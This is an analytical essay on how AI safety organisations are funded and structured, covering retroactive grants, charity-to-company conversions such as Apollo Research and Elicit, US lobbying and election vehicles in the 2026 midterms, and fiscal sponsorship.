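In the comments on *Don't default to nonprofit*, Austin proposed that funders in the field normally pay for work after it succeeds. Large funders such as Coefficient Giving would act as final buyers, assessing what an organisation had achieved and then paying for it through large prizes or retroactive grants. New organisations would be companies by default, and a range of smaller funders would buy their shares early, hoping to receive part of the later reward. Austin's models are Stripe's Frontier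 initiative and Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

The proposal would give early funders a reason to look for good projects and compete for them, but it would not automatically save money. Suppose a safety project costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of success, with the outcome known after five years. Investors who want a return of 10% a year would need a reward of about $16.1 million for each success. A funder that instead made ten grants of $1 million would expect one success for $10 million. That $10 million, invested for five years at the same rate, would also grow to about $16.1 million, so the two methods cost the same.

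The benefit has to come from choosing better projects. If investors could find projects with a 20% chance of success, the necessary reward would fall to about $8.1 million. Austin thinks markets choose better than central planners on a large scale, and doubts that Coefficient is especially good at helping very young organisations. Ben Stewart replied that most venture capitalists have never founded a company either, and that Coefficient has guided hundreds of organisations through their early growth.

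Measuring success is a bigger difficulty. Austin concedes that teams of skilled grant-makers would have to work out what had happened and how much of it to count, so the proposal would not remove the shortage of such people. Stewart points out that investors can look at profits, whereas assessing impact requires uncertain judgements or measures that people can game. Nobody can count the catastrophes a monitoring tool has prevented in the way a funder can count the tons of carbon a company has removed.

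SFF's speculators already work under a small version of this system, since later judgements determine their budgets. But the recommenders make those judgements within months, usually before anyone can see what a project has achieved. A speculator who wants a larger budget should therefore predict what the recommenders will like, which is a useful skill but a different one from predicting impact.

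Rewards also encourage dangerous gambles, because a funder can pay for good results but usually cannot collect money for bad ones. For example, a project that is equally likely to do $10 million of good or $30 million of harm does $10 million of net harm on average. But if the funder pays the full value of good results, investors can expect an average reward of $5 million. The funder could reduce this problem by refusing to reward projects that looked reckless at the start, even if they turned out well. Investors would then have to predict both the outcome and the funder's later opinion of the risk.

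Investors would also have to believe that the money will still be there, and the closures of Coefficient's forecasting fund and the FTX Future Fund give them reason to doubt it. A binding contract would reassure them, but it needs a precise definition of success. Advance purchases and prizes for specific results are therefore easier to start with than a general promise to reward impact.

### Do grants enrich private owners?

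The main objection to non-dilutive grants is that a donor's money can make a company's owners rich. Suppose the founders own a company worth $5 million that needs another $1 million. An investor who provided it would get a sixth of the shares. If someone later bought the company for $60 million, the investor would get $10 million and the founders $50 million. If the $1 million were a grant instead, the founders would get all $60 million. If it were a program-related investment, the foundation that made it would get the $10 million and could spend it on more safety work.

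This objection matters less when a company fails, as most start-ups do, because its owners gain nothing beyond their salaries. It is strongest when the company could easily have raised the money elsewhere, because the grant then adds to the owners' wealth without adding much safety work. Stewart asked why anyone would consider giving philanthropic money to very rich companies, and the same question applies on a smaller scale to a start-up with willing investors.

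SFC's main safeguard is restricting what a grant can be spent on, but how well this works depends on the grant. Apollo's $315,000 grant is for research on scheming and for governance work, which customers are unlikely to pay for. TamperSec's $598,000 grant is for hardware security, which is close to the company's whole business, so the restriction excludes very little. Even a narrow restriction fails if the company would have done the work anyway. A firm that had already set aside $300,000 for open research could accept a $300,000 grant for it and spend its own money on sales.

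The duty to publish under open licences is stronger, because the public receives something whether or not the owners become rich. But it applies least to products that must stay secret to be safe, including some of the verification hardware that SFF's donors have supported most generously.

Andrew Mazzotta, another commenter on the essay, asked whether donors could provide a company's first money and leave the founders with all the shares. He saw this as a way to protect founders from investors who care only about profit. Non-dilutive grants do have this benefit, since a donor who takes no shares adds no pressure to sell the company or raise its profits. But full ownership also leaves the founders free to abandon the mission and keep the proceeds. Austin's hope that rich founders will fund new projects likewise depends on the founders' choices.

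As a middle course, a donor could ask for repayment only if the company does well. For example, a $300,000 grant might have to be repaid if the owners sell the company for more than $20 million. The founders would keep control and owe nothing if they failed, and the donor could reuse any money repaid. SFC's model letter has no such clause, though SFF can recommend an investment instead of a grant. For small awards, a simple grant may still be better, because negotiating and tracking a $50,000 stake could cost more than the stake is likely to return.

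## How does a charity's work move into a company?

Some safety companies began as charities, so donors paid for their research and software before they had investors. Staff can resign to start or join a new company, as researchers from Epoch did when they founded Mechanize, but they cannot simply take the charity's property with them.

### Why the company has to pay

A charity must keep its assets in charitable use permanently, even if all its staff decide that a company would do the work better. Those assets include software, data, patents, a well-known name and unspent grants. The charity may sell assets at a fair price, but it must use the proceeds for its charitable purpose. If it sold them too cheaply, it would be giving donated money to the company's shareholders.

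A fair price is hard to reach because the same people are often on both sides of the sale. A founder who runs the charity should want a high price, but gains from a low one as part owner of the company. Suppose a company that the founder controls pays $500,000 for software worth $2 million. US law treats the $1.5 million shortfall much like an excessive salary. The company would owe a tax of 25%, or $375,000, and would have to pay the charity the shortfall with interest. If it did not pay the charity in time, it would owe another $3 million.

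The approval procedure that protects a charity when it sets salaries also protects it in a sale, as long as the board members who approve the price have no stake in the company. A charity that transfers more than a quarter of its assets must report this on the IRS's *Schedule N (Form 990)* (2024) and name any of its leaders who work for or have a stake in the company that receives the assets. State attorneys general also supervise charitable assets, and OpenAI got approval from two of them before its 2025 restructuring, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

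### Who gets what: an example

A charity might spend $5 million of donations on software for monitoring AI agents. If its founders then set up a company to sell the software, an independent valuer might decide that the software is worth $2 million. The valuer could reach that figure by estimating the cost of rebuilding it, for example with four engineers who each cost $250,000 a year and need two years. The other $3 million would have paid for failed experiments, published papers and staff training, which a buyer would not have to pay for again.

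Investors put $8 million into the company for 40% of its shares, which values it at $20 million. The founders and staff hold the other 60%. The company pays the charity $2 million for the software and keeps $6 million to fund its growth. If a larger firm later buys the company for $100 million, the investors receive $40 million, the founders and staff receive $60 million, and the charity receives nothing beyond its original $2 million.

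Donations paid for all of the early work, and taxpayers bore part of the cost. If every donor saved tax at 37%, the government gave up $1.85 million in revenue on the $5 million of donations.

The sale was legal and the price was fair, but the charity received only a small part of the value its donors had helped to create. After the sale, the company has software worth $2 million and $6 million in cash. The other $12 million that investors are paying for is in the team, its reputation and its prospects. Donations helped to build these too, but a charity does not own its employees' skills and cannot charge for them. It can charge for its name and customer contracts if the company takes them over, so the valuer should count both.

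### Apollo Research

Apollo Research had said publicly since its launch in 2023 that it might become a company, and it says it was open about this with the foundations that supported it. Donors who disliked the idea could therefore have asked for conditions or given elsewhere.

Besides citing growing demand, Apollo explained the change in January 2026 by saying that safety research and tools were far behind what the risks required, and that a company could more easily grow to the necessary size. This is a better argument for a company than demand alone, because a charity can also serve paying customers but can't sell shares to fund growth.

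Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer. The new company then paid the non-profit entity that amount for it. Apollo's announcement does not give the price or mention any shares for the non-profit. An outside valuation is much better than a figure the founders choose, but Apollo hired the valuer and was also the buyer. Without the price, donors can't judge whether the non-profit got a good deal.

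The company set up a product team separate from its researchers. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to accept in its first funding round. Besides 50Y, the investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund. Apollo reserved board seats for directors who may put the mission first.

In January the future of the non-profit was still undecided. Apollo said only that the remaining funds would go towards the non-profit's mission, for example by supporting other evaluators, research on scheming or work on the governance of AI systems that escape human control. The decision matters a great deal to past donors because the non-profit holds the proceeds of the sale.

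By May the company was selling two versions of its product, Watcher. One blocks or redirects an AI agent while it is working, and the other helps customers analyse what their agents have done. The monitoring team was split between research and product development. Apollo Research had also opened a San Francisco office with three staff and was about to open one in Washington. It wanted to have more than ten staff in San Francisco by the end of the year. In the autumn its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI.

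Apollo's research on scheming has moved further from anything a customer would obviously buy. Apollo used to concentrate on testing current models. It now gives priority to working out whether future models will scheme, because it thinks tests of current models cannot answer that question. This is some evidence that becoming a company has not pulled its researchers towards the product. But the company is less than a year old and still has investors' money to spend. The pressure to work on the product will be greater if sales disappoint and it has to choose between funding research and hiring product engineers.

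### Luthien

Luthien changed from a non-profit into a company partly to join an accelerator, and its transition was simpler because the organisation was young. It contacted everyone who had supported the non-profit and decided what to do with each grant individually.

Luthien considered it unnecessary for the new company to buy intellectual property from the non-profit, because the founders had signed agreements at incorporation that assigned their own technology directly to the company. Such agreements work only for technology the founders own. Software that a charity pays its staff to write normally belongs to the charity, and the founders cannot avoid a sale by claiming it as their own.

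Luthien's experience suggests that founders who are likely to want a company should switch to one early, while they have few donors to consult and little property to value. They could also agree at the start who will own the work, and tell donors before accepting their money.

### Elicit

Andreas Stuhlmüller considered founding a start-up before he founded the charity Ought. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, he explained that he chose a non-profit research lab because AI was then too weak for the reasoning tools he wanted to build. In some of Ought's early experiments, people played the part of AI systems. One person read a long text, and another, who had seen much less of it, judged the first person's work. Ought wanted to learn how humans could check an AI system that had read more than they had.

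In 2021 Ought started building Elicit, an AI research assistant. Jungwon Byun, who founded the company with Stuhlmüller, said in the same interview that a product helps people more directly than research, which somebody else must first turn into a product.

Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, Elicit, in 2023, and most of its staff moved there. Ought (2023) says that three directors with no financial interest in Elicit, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, approved the sale with advice from non-profit lawyers and an independent valuation. They wanted Elicit to be able to raise money and grow, and they thought the sale made financial sense for Ought because it received shares in the company. Byun called the change "not that eventful", since the team was already releasing new versions every week as a non-profit.

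The directors may have been less independent than this account suggests. Ought's tax return for the year to February 2023, reproduced in Siviq's *Ought Inc*, lists Stuhlmüller as the charity's sole member. A non-profit's member has some of a shareholder's powers but no right to its profits. Stuhlmüller alone could elect directors, and he had a vote on any sale of substantially all the charity's assets. Unless this changed before the sale, the directors who approved it owed their seats to a founder of the buyer. Ought did take steps to separate the charity from the buyer. Its conflict-of-interest policy required the board to decide without the person who had the conflict in the room, and Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as chief executive in August 2023, a month before Ought announced the sale.

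Elicit started with more than 200,000 users a month and $9 million from investors led by Fifty Years, the fund that later led Apollo's round under the name 50Y. Its annual recurring revenue passed $1 million within four months of its launch. In February 2025 the company raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. By then it had more than 400,000 users a month and planned to expand from academic research into business and government decisions. That plan fits Ought's broad mission of improving reasoning, but it takes the company further from the question of how to check powerful AI systems.

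The charity has probably gained from this growth. Donors gave Ought about $14.6 million up to February 2024, according to the annual figures in ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, and its net assets were then $2 million. Over the next year Ought spent just $43,510, and its net assets rose to $10.1 million. The summary of its tax return on Siviq does not identify the source of the gain, but a rise in the value of Ought's shares in Elicit is a plausible explanation, because the financial year ended in the same month as Elicit's $22 million round. If so, Ought has recovered much of the donors' money on paper, although it cannot use shares in a private company to pay for research until someone buys them.

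In the year of the sale, Ought's net assets fell by about $3.75 million, although it spent only $250,000 more than it took in. The other $3.5 million may reflect how Ought accounted for the transfer, but the published summaries include no explanation.

### Did donors take the risk for other people's gain?

The history of Ought shows why some donors might object to conversions. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted the charity $525,000 in May 2018 (*Ought — General Support (2018)*). At the time, Ought had no product and had raised only $118,275 in the previous financial year. The investors of 2023 could see a working product with a large audience. Less than three months before the sale, the Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) listed a $358,000 grant for general support. The institute knew Ought was building Elicit, but its money went to a charity whose staff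 and main product soon moved to a company.

One reply is that donors wanted useful work and never expected a financial return. Stuhlmüller's account suggests that a start-up would have struggled in those early years, so without donations there might have been no Elicit to invest in. If the company brings better reasoning to more people than the charity could have reached, the donations achieved more of what the donors wanted.

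That reply is reasonable, but it does not explain why the charity should give up a share of the profit. Austin of Manifund defends large gains for founders partly because shares show who deserves credit for a success. Ben Stewart replies to Carol N and Austin that it is not obvious that companies assign credit better. Even if Austin is right, donors who supported an idea before any investor would fund it also deserve some of the credit, so his argument supports a stake for the charity as well as the founders.

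If founders can pay for the riskiest years with donations, then convert the charity into a company and keep most of the later gain, some will start charities simply because donations are the cheapest start-up capital. Donors who notice this may set more conditions or stop funding early research that could become a product. That would also hurt founders who never intend to convert.

### What could the charity ask for?

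The most direct remedy is to pay the charity partly or wholly in shares, as Elicit did. In the example, the company would not have to pay the full $2 million in cash, so it could raise less from investors and still have $6 million for growth. Its valuation would still be $20 million.

| Payment for the software | Charity, if the company fails | Charity, if it sells for $100 million | Investors, if it sells | Founders and staff, if it sells |
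|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million in cash | $2 million | $2 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| $1 million in cash, $1 million in shares | $1 million | $6 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| $2 million in shares | Nothing | $10 million | $30 million | $60 million |

The founders do equally well in every case, because the charity's shares replace shares that the company would otherwise have sold to investors. The table ignores later rounds of investment, which would shrink everyone's percentage, and any right of the investors to be paid first. Shares are riskier for the charity than cash. If the company will either fail or be sold for $100 million, the shares are worth more than cash on average only when the chance of it being sold is above 20%. A charity that still has researchers to pay may need the cash, while one with almost no expenses, like Ought after the sale, can wait.

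Universities have long held such stakes. The foundation that manages patents for the University of Wisconsin–Madison held $60.9 million of investments in start-up companies in June 2024 (WARF, 2024). It also had $3.1 billion in other investments, so it could easily survive the failure of every start-up. A safety charity whose only large asset is one company's shares is much more vulnerable to that company's failure. It would also have a financial reason to treat that company leniently, which would be a serious problem if the charity tested or criticised AI products.

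**A licence** lets the company use the software while the charity continues to own it. If the company has revenue of $20 million a year and pays 3% of it for the licence, the charity receives $600,000 a year, and the total passes $2 million in the fourth year. The charity could also license the software to others, or withdraw the company's licence if it abandoned agreed safety work. Investors may refuse to fund a company that could lose its main product. Payments may also shrink as engineers replace the original code, unless the contract covers later versions.

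**A repayable grant** deals with the problem before any conversion. A foundation that gives a charity $1 million could require any company that takes over the work to repay the money from 5% of its revenue. A company earning $10 million a year in revenue would repay the grant in two years, and the foundation could then fund another project. The original grant agreement has to include this condition, because a donor who has already given money for general support has little power to add it later. The repayments should go to a foundation or another charity, because donors who have taken a tax deduction should not get the money back.

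**Independent approval of the price** is useful whichever form the payment takes. The charity should choose its own lawyers and valuer, and directors whom the founder did not appoint should make the decision. The valuer should also see the terms investors are offering. In the example, a valuer who did not know investors were about to value the company at $20 million might put too low a price on the charity's name or software. The charity could publish the price and the method so that donors could check them. For an organisation as young as Luthien, the fees for this process might exceed the value of anything it had to sell.

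## Which organisations may lobby and spend on elections?

Becoming a company helps a team that needs capital, but a group that wants Congress to pass a law has nothing to sell to investors and instead needs freedom to lobby, and sometimes to support candidates. A US charity may lobby only up to a cap and may not support candidates at all, so groups that want to do more set up other kinds of non-profit.

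### The legal forms

A social welfare organisation may lobby without limit. According to the IRS, lobbying can be its main activity, as long as the laws it seeks are relevant to its purpose. It can also start quickly, because it only has to notify the IRS within 60 days of forming, while a new charity may wait months for a decision.

A social welfare organisation may also support or oppose candidates, but not as its primary activity. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the usual interpretation is that election work must stay below half of its spending. The law is less precise. Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* that staff time and other resources count as well as money, and that Congress has stopped the IRS from writing clearer rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied a possibly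 stricter test that bars any substantial purpose besides social welfare. Few cases show what that would mean for election spending, so a cautious organisation would stay well below half.

If the organisation spends money on elections, it may also owe tax, at 21% of its investment income or its election spending, whichever is smaller. With $300,000 of investment income and $5 million of election spending, it would owe $63,000.

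A political action committee (PAC) exists mainly to influence elections. A traditional PAC may give money directly to candidates, but it may accept at most $5,000 a year from each donor and nothing from companies. A super PAC may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions. It may buy advertisements for or against federal candidates, but it may not give them money or plan the advertisements with them. Neither kind may take money from foreign nationals, so Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, cannot donate to either.

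Schadler and Ratliff (2024), in *The Connection*, a legal guide for advocacy groups, compare the forms in detail. The main differences are:

| Form | Lobbying | Elections | Does the public learn donors' names? | Can donors deduct gifts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Up to a cap | No support for candidates | Generally no | Yes |
| Social welfare organisation | No limit | Allowed as a secondary activity | Generally no | No |
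| Traditional PAC | Very little | Gifts to candidates, usually up to $5,000 per election, and its own advertisements | Yes, above a threshold | No |
| Super PAC | Very little | Unlimited independent advertisements | Yes, above a threshold | No |

The disclosure rule for super PACs has a large gap, because the donor a super PAC names may be a social welfare organisation. That organisation must keep a record of its own large donors but, according to the IRS, generally does not have to report their names, even to the IRS itself.

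### How a charity and an advocacy group work together

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a charity may set up a separate social welfare organisation to lobby. AI safety groups use this arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a social welfare organisation that lobbies for specific bills, and the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) is its sister charity. CRI's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* explains that CRI does policy research and educational work, and that the two organisations may share resources under a formal legal agreement. The charity Center for AI Safety has a similar partner, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

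A charity and its paired advocacy group can share an office and even their entire staff. They need separate boards, bank accounts, minutes and tax returns, although the same people may sit on both boards. Schadler and Ratliff recommend that most of the charity's directors not sit on the advocacy group's board if that group works on elections.

The charity must not subsidise its partner advocacy group. Shared employees therefore record their hours for each organisation, and the advocacy group pays its share of their salaries and of the rent. If the charity pays $2 million for shared staff and $300,000 for an office, and the staff spend 40% of their time on advocacy, the advocacy group owes the charity $920,000. It should pay within 30 to 60 days, since a long delay would amount to an interest-free loan. When the right split is unclear, the advocacy group should err towards overpaying, because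 it may freely give money to the charity but the charity may not do the same for it.

Sharing research is easier. The charity can publish a study of AI incidents, and the lobbyists can cite it to legislators, as anyone else could. But the charity must not let its partner use the charity's materials to support candidates.

The charity may also make a grant to its partner for a specific research project, with a written agreement and regular reports. A grant for lobbying is legal, but it counts against the charity's own lobbying allowance. If the charity gave $25,000 for lobbying and the agreement limited appeals to the public to $5,000, the other $20,000 would count as direct lobbying. Without that limit, the full $25,000 could count against the much smaller allowance for appeals to the public.

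These procedures require a lawyer and a bookkeeper, so they make little sense for a single campaign that would fit under the charity's cap. For a group that lobbies every year, the cost is small compared with the freedom it gains.

### What a $1 million gift costs the donor

A donor with an income of $5 million who pays income tax at the top rate of 37% saves $341,250 in tax by giving $1 million in cash to a charity. The first $25,000 of the gift (0.5% of the donor's income) is not deductible, and the saving on the remaining $975,000 is limited to 35%. The same gift to a social welfare organisation saves no income tax, although it is free of gift tax.

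Both costs fall if the donor gives AI company shares that they acquired for almost nothing, because selling $1 million of those shares could leave the donor with only $762,000 after federal tax.

| Gift worth $1 million | Cost to the donor if a charity receives it | Cost to the donor if a social welfare organisation receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $658,750 | $1,000,000 |
| Shares that cost almost nothing | $420,750 | $762,000 |

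A social welfare organisation can normally sell donated shares without paying tax. But if it spent all the proceeds on elections, the gain would count as investment income, and about $174,000 of the $1 million would go to tax.

The difference is larger for money that a donor has already set aside for charity. Foundations and donor-advised funds cannot fund election campaigns, so political groups have to look for companies and for donors who will spend their own taxed money.

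### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks dominated spending on AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It says it supports candidates who understand the need for a national framework, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Opponents of stricter rules argue that such rules could hold back innovation and help China.

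Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the network $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports $100 million in total support tied to Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that the network said it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million.

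Public First, which wants stronger AI safeguards, has a social welfare organisation, Public First Action, with ties to three super PACs, one for each party and one that supports both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that sum at the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic. Anthropic later gave another $20 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* describes Anthropic's $40 million as half of the $80 million, but the second gift raised the total to at least $100 million, so Anthropic's share is at most 40%.

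Anthropic said it made its first gift because vast resources had gone to opponents of AI safety rules, while few organised efforts supported people who understood the stakes (Birnbaum, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*). In April, Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred Public First Action from using the money to influence federal elections, although journalists had widely assumed it would pay for election advertisements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

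Anthropic's restriction has less effect than it seems to. If election work must stay below half of an organisation's spending, each dollar it spends on public education allows it to spend almost a dollar on elections. Anthropic's $20 million could therefore allow the organisation to spend nearly $20 million of other donors' money on supporting candidates.

Estimates of total spending differ. A tracker that Stan cites counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Together, these two figures exceed $117 million, probably because they include state races and advertisements that the tracker leaves out.

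The table shows some of the main races. Its figures come from Stan; NDTV Profit; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil*; and UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Guardrails Alliance is a smaller group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
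| South Carolina, Senate | Super PACs linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee narrowly won |
| California, House | Public First: $3 million to a committee that supported Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| California, House | Guardrails Alliance: $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, and more against Jimmy Gomez | Gonzalez-Torres beat Gomez |
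| Montana, House | Leading the Future: over $590,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican. Guardrails Alliance spent against him | Flint lost |

Bores had helped to write New York's RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from official filings that this contest took $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but that does not show its money decided the race. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the losing side, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

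Graham's defeat is equally hard to attribute to AI. Andrews did attack her as "Data Center Darline", and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. But Democrats did well across the country, including in places where AI groups spent nothing.

Both sides claimed success. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, with two races still undecided, while 10 of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future's higher rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

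A winning candidate may also disappoint the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### What political freedom costs

**Secrecy** about donors is awkward for a movement that asks AI companies to be more open. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming its donors. Anonymity can be reasonable for a donor who works at an AI developer and wants the government to regulate it, but voters cannot tell that donor from a company with a commercial interest in the rules.

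Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, can also run advertisements without naming donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

Company money makes it harder to argue for safety rules on their merits. Anthropic might support a rule because it reduces danger, because competitors would find it more expensive to follow, or both. A safety group that shares Anthropic's view for its own reasons still looks like an ally of one company against another. Such money can also fall through, as when Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff protested about the Bores race.

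**Partisan identification** could make legislation harder to pass. Both networks support candidates from both parties, and their advertisements often avoid AI altogether. One advertisement praised the Republican Celeste Maloy by quoting President Trump. But most Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, while many Democrats won by campaigning against the technology industry. If safety rules look like a Democratic cause, they may be hard to pass in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point when he urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. The group's donors have an easier task because they need fewer allies to block a bill than its supporters need to pass it.

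**Damage to linked research groups** is the risk that matters most to a charity. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and CRI both refuse money from industry. But ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, as ARI's president. Carson also co-founded Public First, which has accepted millions from Anthropic. The organisations are legally separate, but a legislator whose opponent received Public First's support may not see CRI's research as neutral. Schadler and Ratliff warn that journalists may link a charity to a political group's aims even when both follow every rule.

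Lobbying poses less risk to a research charity's reputation than election work does, since a legislator who disagrees with a lobbyist today may need that lobbyist's expertise next year. The charity can therefore get most of what it needs from a partner that lobbies but stays out of elections. Groups with different leaders and donors can support candidates without risking the charity's reputation.

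### Britain and the European Union

British law restricts election spending more tightly than US law does. Charities may campaign for policies that further their purpose, but nobody can form the equivalent of a super PAC. The law bans paid political advertising on television and radio. Before the 2024 general election, it also limited each outside campaign group to less than £1 million across the country, so a British group could not have spent $15 million on one candidate, as Public First did for Bores.

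The European Union leaves charity status to its member states, and some are stricter than Britain about campaigning. In 2019 Germany's highest tax court ruled that general political campaigning by the activist group Attac was not charitable. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to identify who paid for them.

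## Which forms suit work whose results are given away?

A new legal form helps a team that wants to sell shares or support candidates. Many research teams want neither, since they publish their work and donors will fund it. They struggle because a university is slow to hire an engineer, or because a short grant runs out before a tool is finished. Such a team can keep a charitable form and change who handles its administration or how long it plans to exist.

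### Administration for university groups

A university researcher who wins a grant still depends on the university to spend it on staff and equipment. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) thought universities often found it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that used to make grants with Jaan Tallinn's money, hires staff, buys equipment and signs contracts on behalf of research groups.

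One of BERI's larger tasks was to provide computing power for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human values. Open Philanthropy recommended giving $1,126,160 to BERI rather than to the university. BERI was to use the money to help set up a computer cluster for the group, buy further computing resources and hire a part-time administrator to look after the machines.

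An outside charity can be quicker than a university, as some smaller jobs show. When the same group held a workshop at short notice and outside office hours, no university staff were available, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI (2017) explained in a grant proposal that it could try out several contractors, typically for two months each, before offering one longer work. It also wanted to hire engineers to reproduce published results and prepare research software for release, which young academics have little reason to do because their careers depend on papers.

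In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 researchers it had helped. The 28 who replied estimated that 35% of their projects would not have happened without BERI, and that another 54% would have taken more time or effort. But they were judging a free service that they might want to use again. If BERI made no difference to the projects of those who did not reply, the 35% would fall to about 17%, which would still be a good result for a small organisation.

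BERI is very small for the amount of work that depends on it. In October 2024 it was looking for only its second core employee in five years, because most of its staff work inside the groups it supports. In a 2026 advertisement, BERI described the deputy director's job as covering what would be five or six roles at a larger organisation. BERI says the deputy should be able to run the organisation within one to two years, and it expects to hire several more people.

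### Projects that share a sponsor

BERI is also a fiscal sponsor. The 2026 grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) names the charity that receives each grant, so it shows which projects share a host. The amounts below exclude some sums that SFF lists separately.

| Host | Projects in SFF's 2026 round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | AI Safety Camp, AISafety Info, AISafety.com, Allelon, Gimbal | $641,000 |
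| BERI | Oxford China Policy Lab, GreenEarth, Existential Risk Laboratory, Conflict Superintelligence Institute, ILINA Program, a joint project with another Berkeley centre | $2.47 million |
| Convergent Research | Oath Technologies, Atlas Computing | $5.75 million |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Eisenstat Research Program, AI Impacts | $851,000 |

The Existential Risk Laboratory belongs to the University of Chicago, which is itself a charity and could have taken the laboratory's $329,000 directly. The money went to BERI instead, presumably for the same reasons that Berkeley's researchers use BERI.

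Sponsors differ in how much they take on. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* describes one sponsor outside the existential-risk ecosystem that charges new projects 15% of revenue under Model A and 10% under Model C. Under Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor. Under Model C, the project is a separate group, and the sponsor receives donations and passes them on to it as grants. A new project with revenue of $300,000 a year would pay $45,000 under Model A or $30,000 under Model C. The extra $15,000 is good value if it saves the project from paying for its own payroll system, accountant and insurance.

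Percentage fees suit small projects better than large ones. At Educopia's 15%, the Oxford China Policy Lab would pay about $209,000 on its SFF grant, which is more than BERI offers its deputy director. A project of that size could afford its own administrator. But a sponsor that loses its largest projects loses the fees that help cover the small ones. Educopia avoids part of this problem by accepting only projects with at least $150,000 in annual revenue, which would exclude Allelon and Gimbal if SFF were their only funder.

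Liability is the sponsor's main risk. Under Model A, Educopia keeps all legal responsibility for a project's staff and activities. If a project dismissed an employee unlawfully, the employee would sue the sponsor, and the cost could weaken the organisation that every other project relies on. A careful sponsor will therefore refuse some risky work, such as experiments with dangerous pathogens, even when donors want to pay for it.

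Ashgro, BERI and Convergent received at least 14% of the money in SFF's round on behalf of 13 projects. If one of them closed, or if Congress passed the bill to tax improper sponsorship, several projects could lose their payroll at the same time. BERI's own funding is also concentrated. By July 2022 it had received roughly $17 million, about half of it from Tallinn or SFF, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022). It later returned all its FTX Future Fund money.

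Projects can change sponsors. The Agent Foundations Field Network received its 2025 grants through Ashgro and its 2026 grant through the Beacon Institute. Moving is easiest between grants, because otherwise the old sponsor has to transfer contracts and unspent money. Some projects may have no choice but to move. One person in BERI's survey had to find another host after leaving an organisation, because the work no longer qualified for BERI's help.

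### Focused research organisations

Some work is unsuited to a university, even a well-administered one. An open-source tool may need 15 engineers for five years, but a university laboratory consists largely of students who need publications and then leave. A company could employ the engineers, but it would have to charge for the tool.

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a team set up to build one tool, dataset or technology and then close. It has full-time staff, a fixed budget and a fixed term, often about five years. Its plan sets milestones, so funders can stop or redirect the work if the team misses them. It publishes what it makes, so the form does not suit a business that needs revenue.

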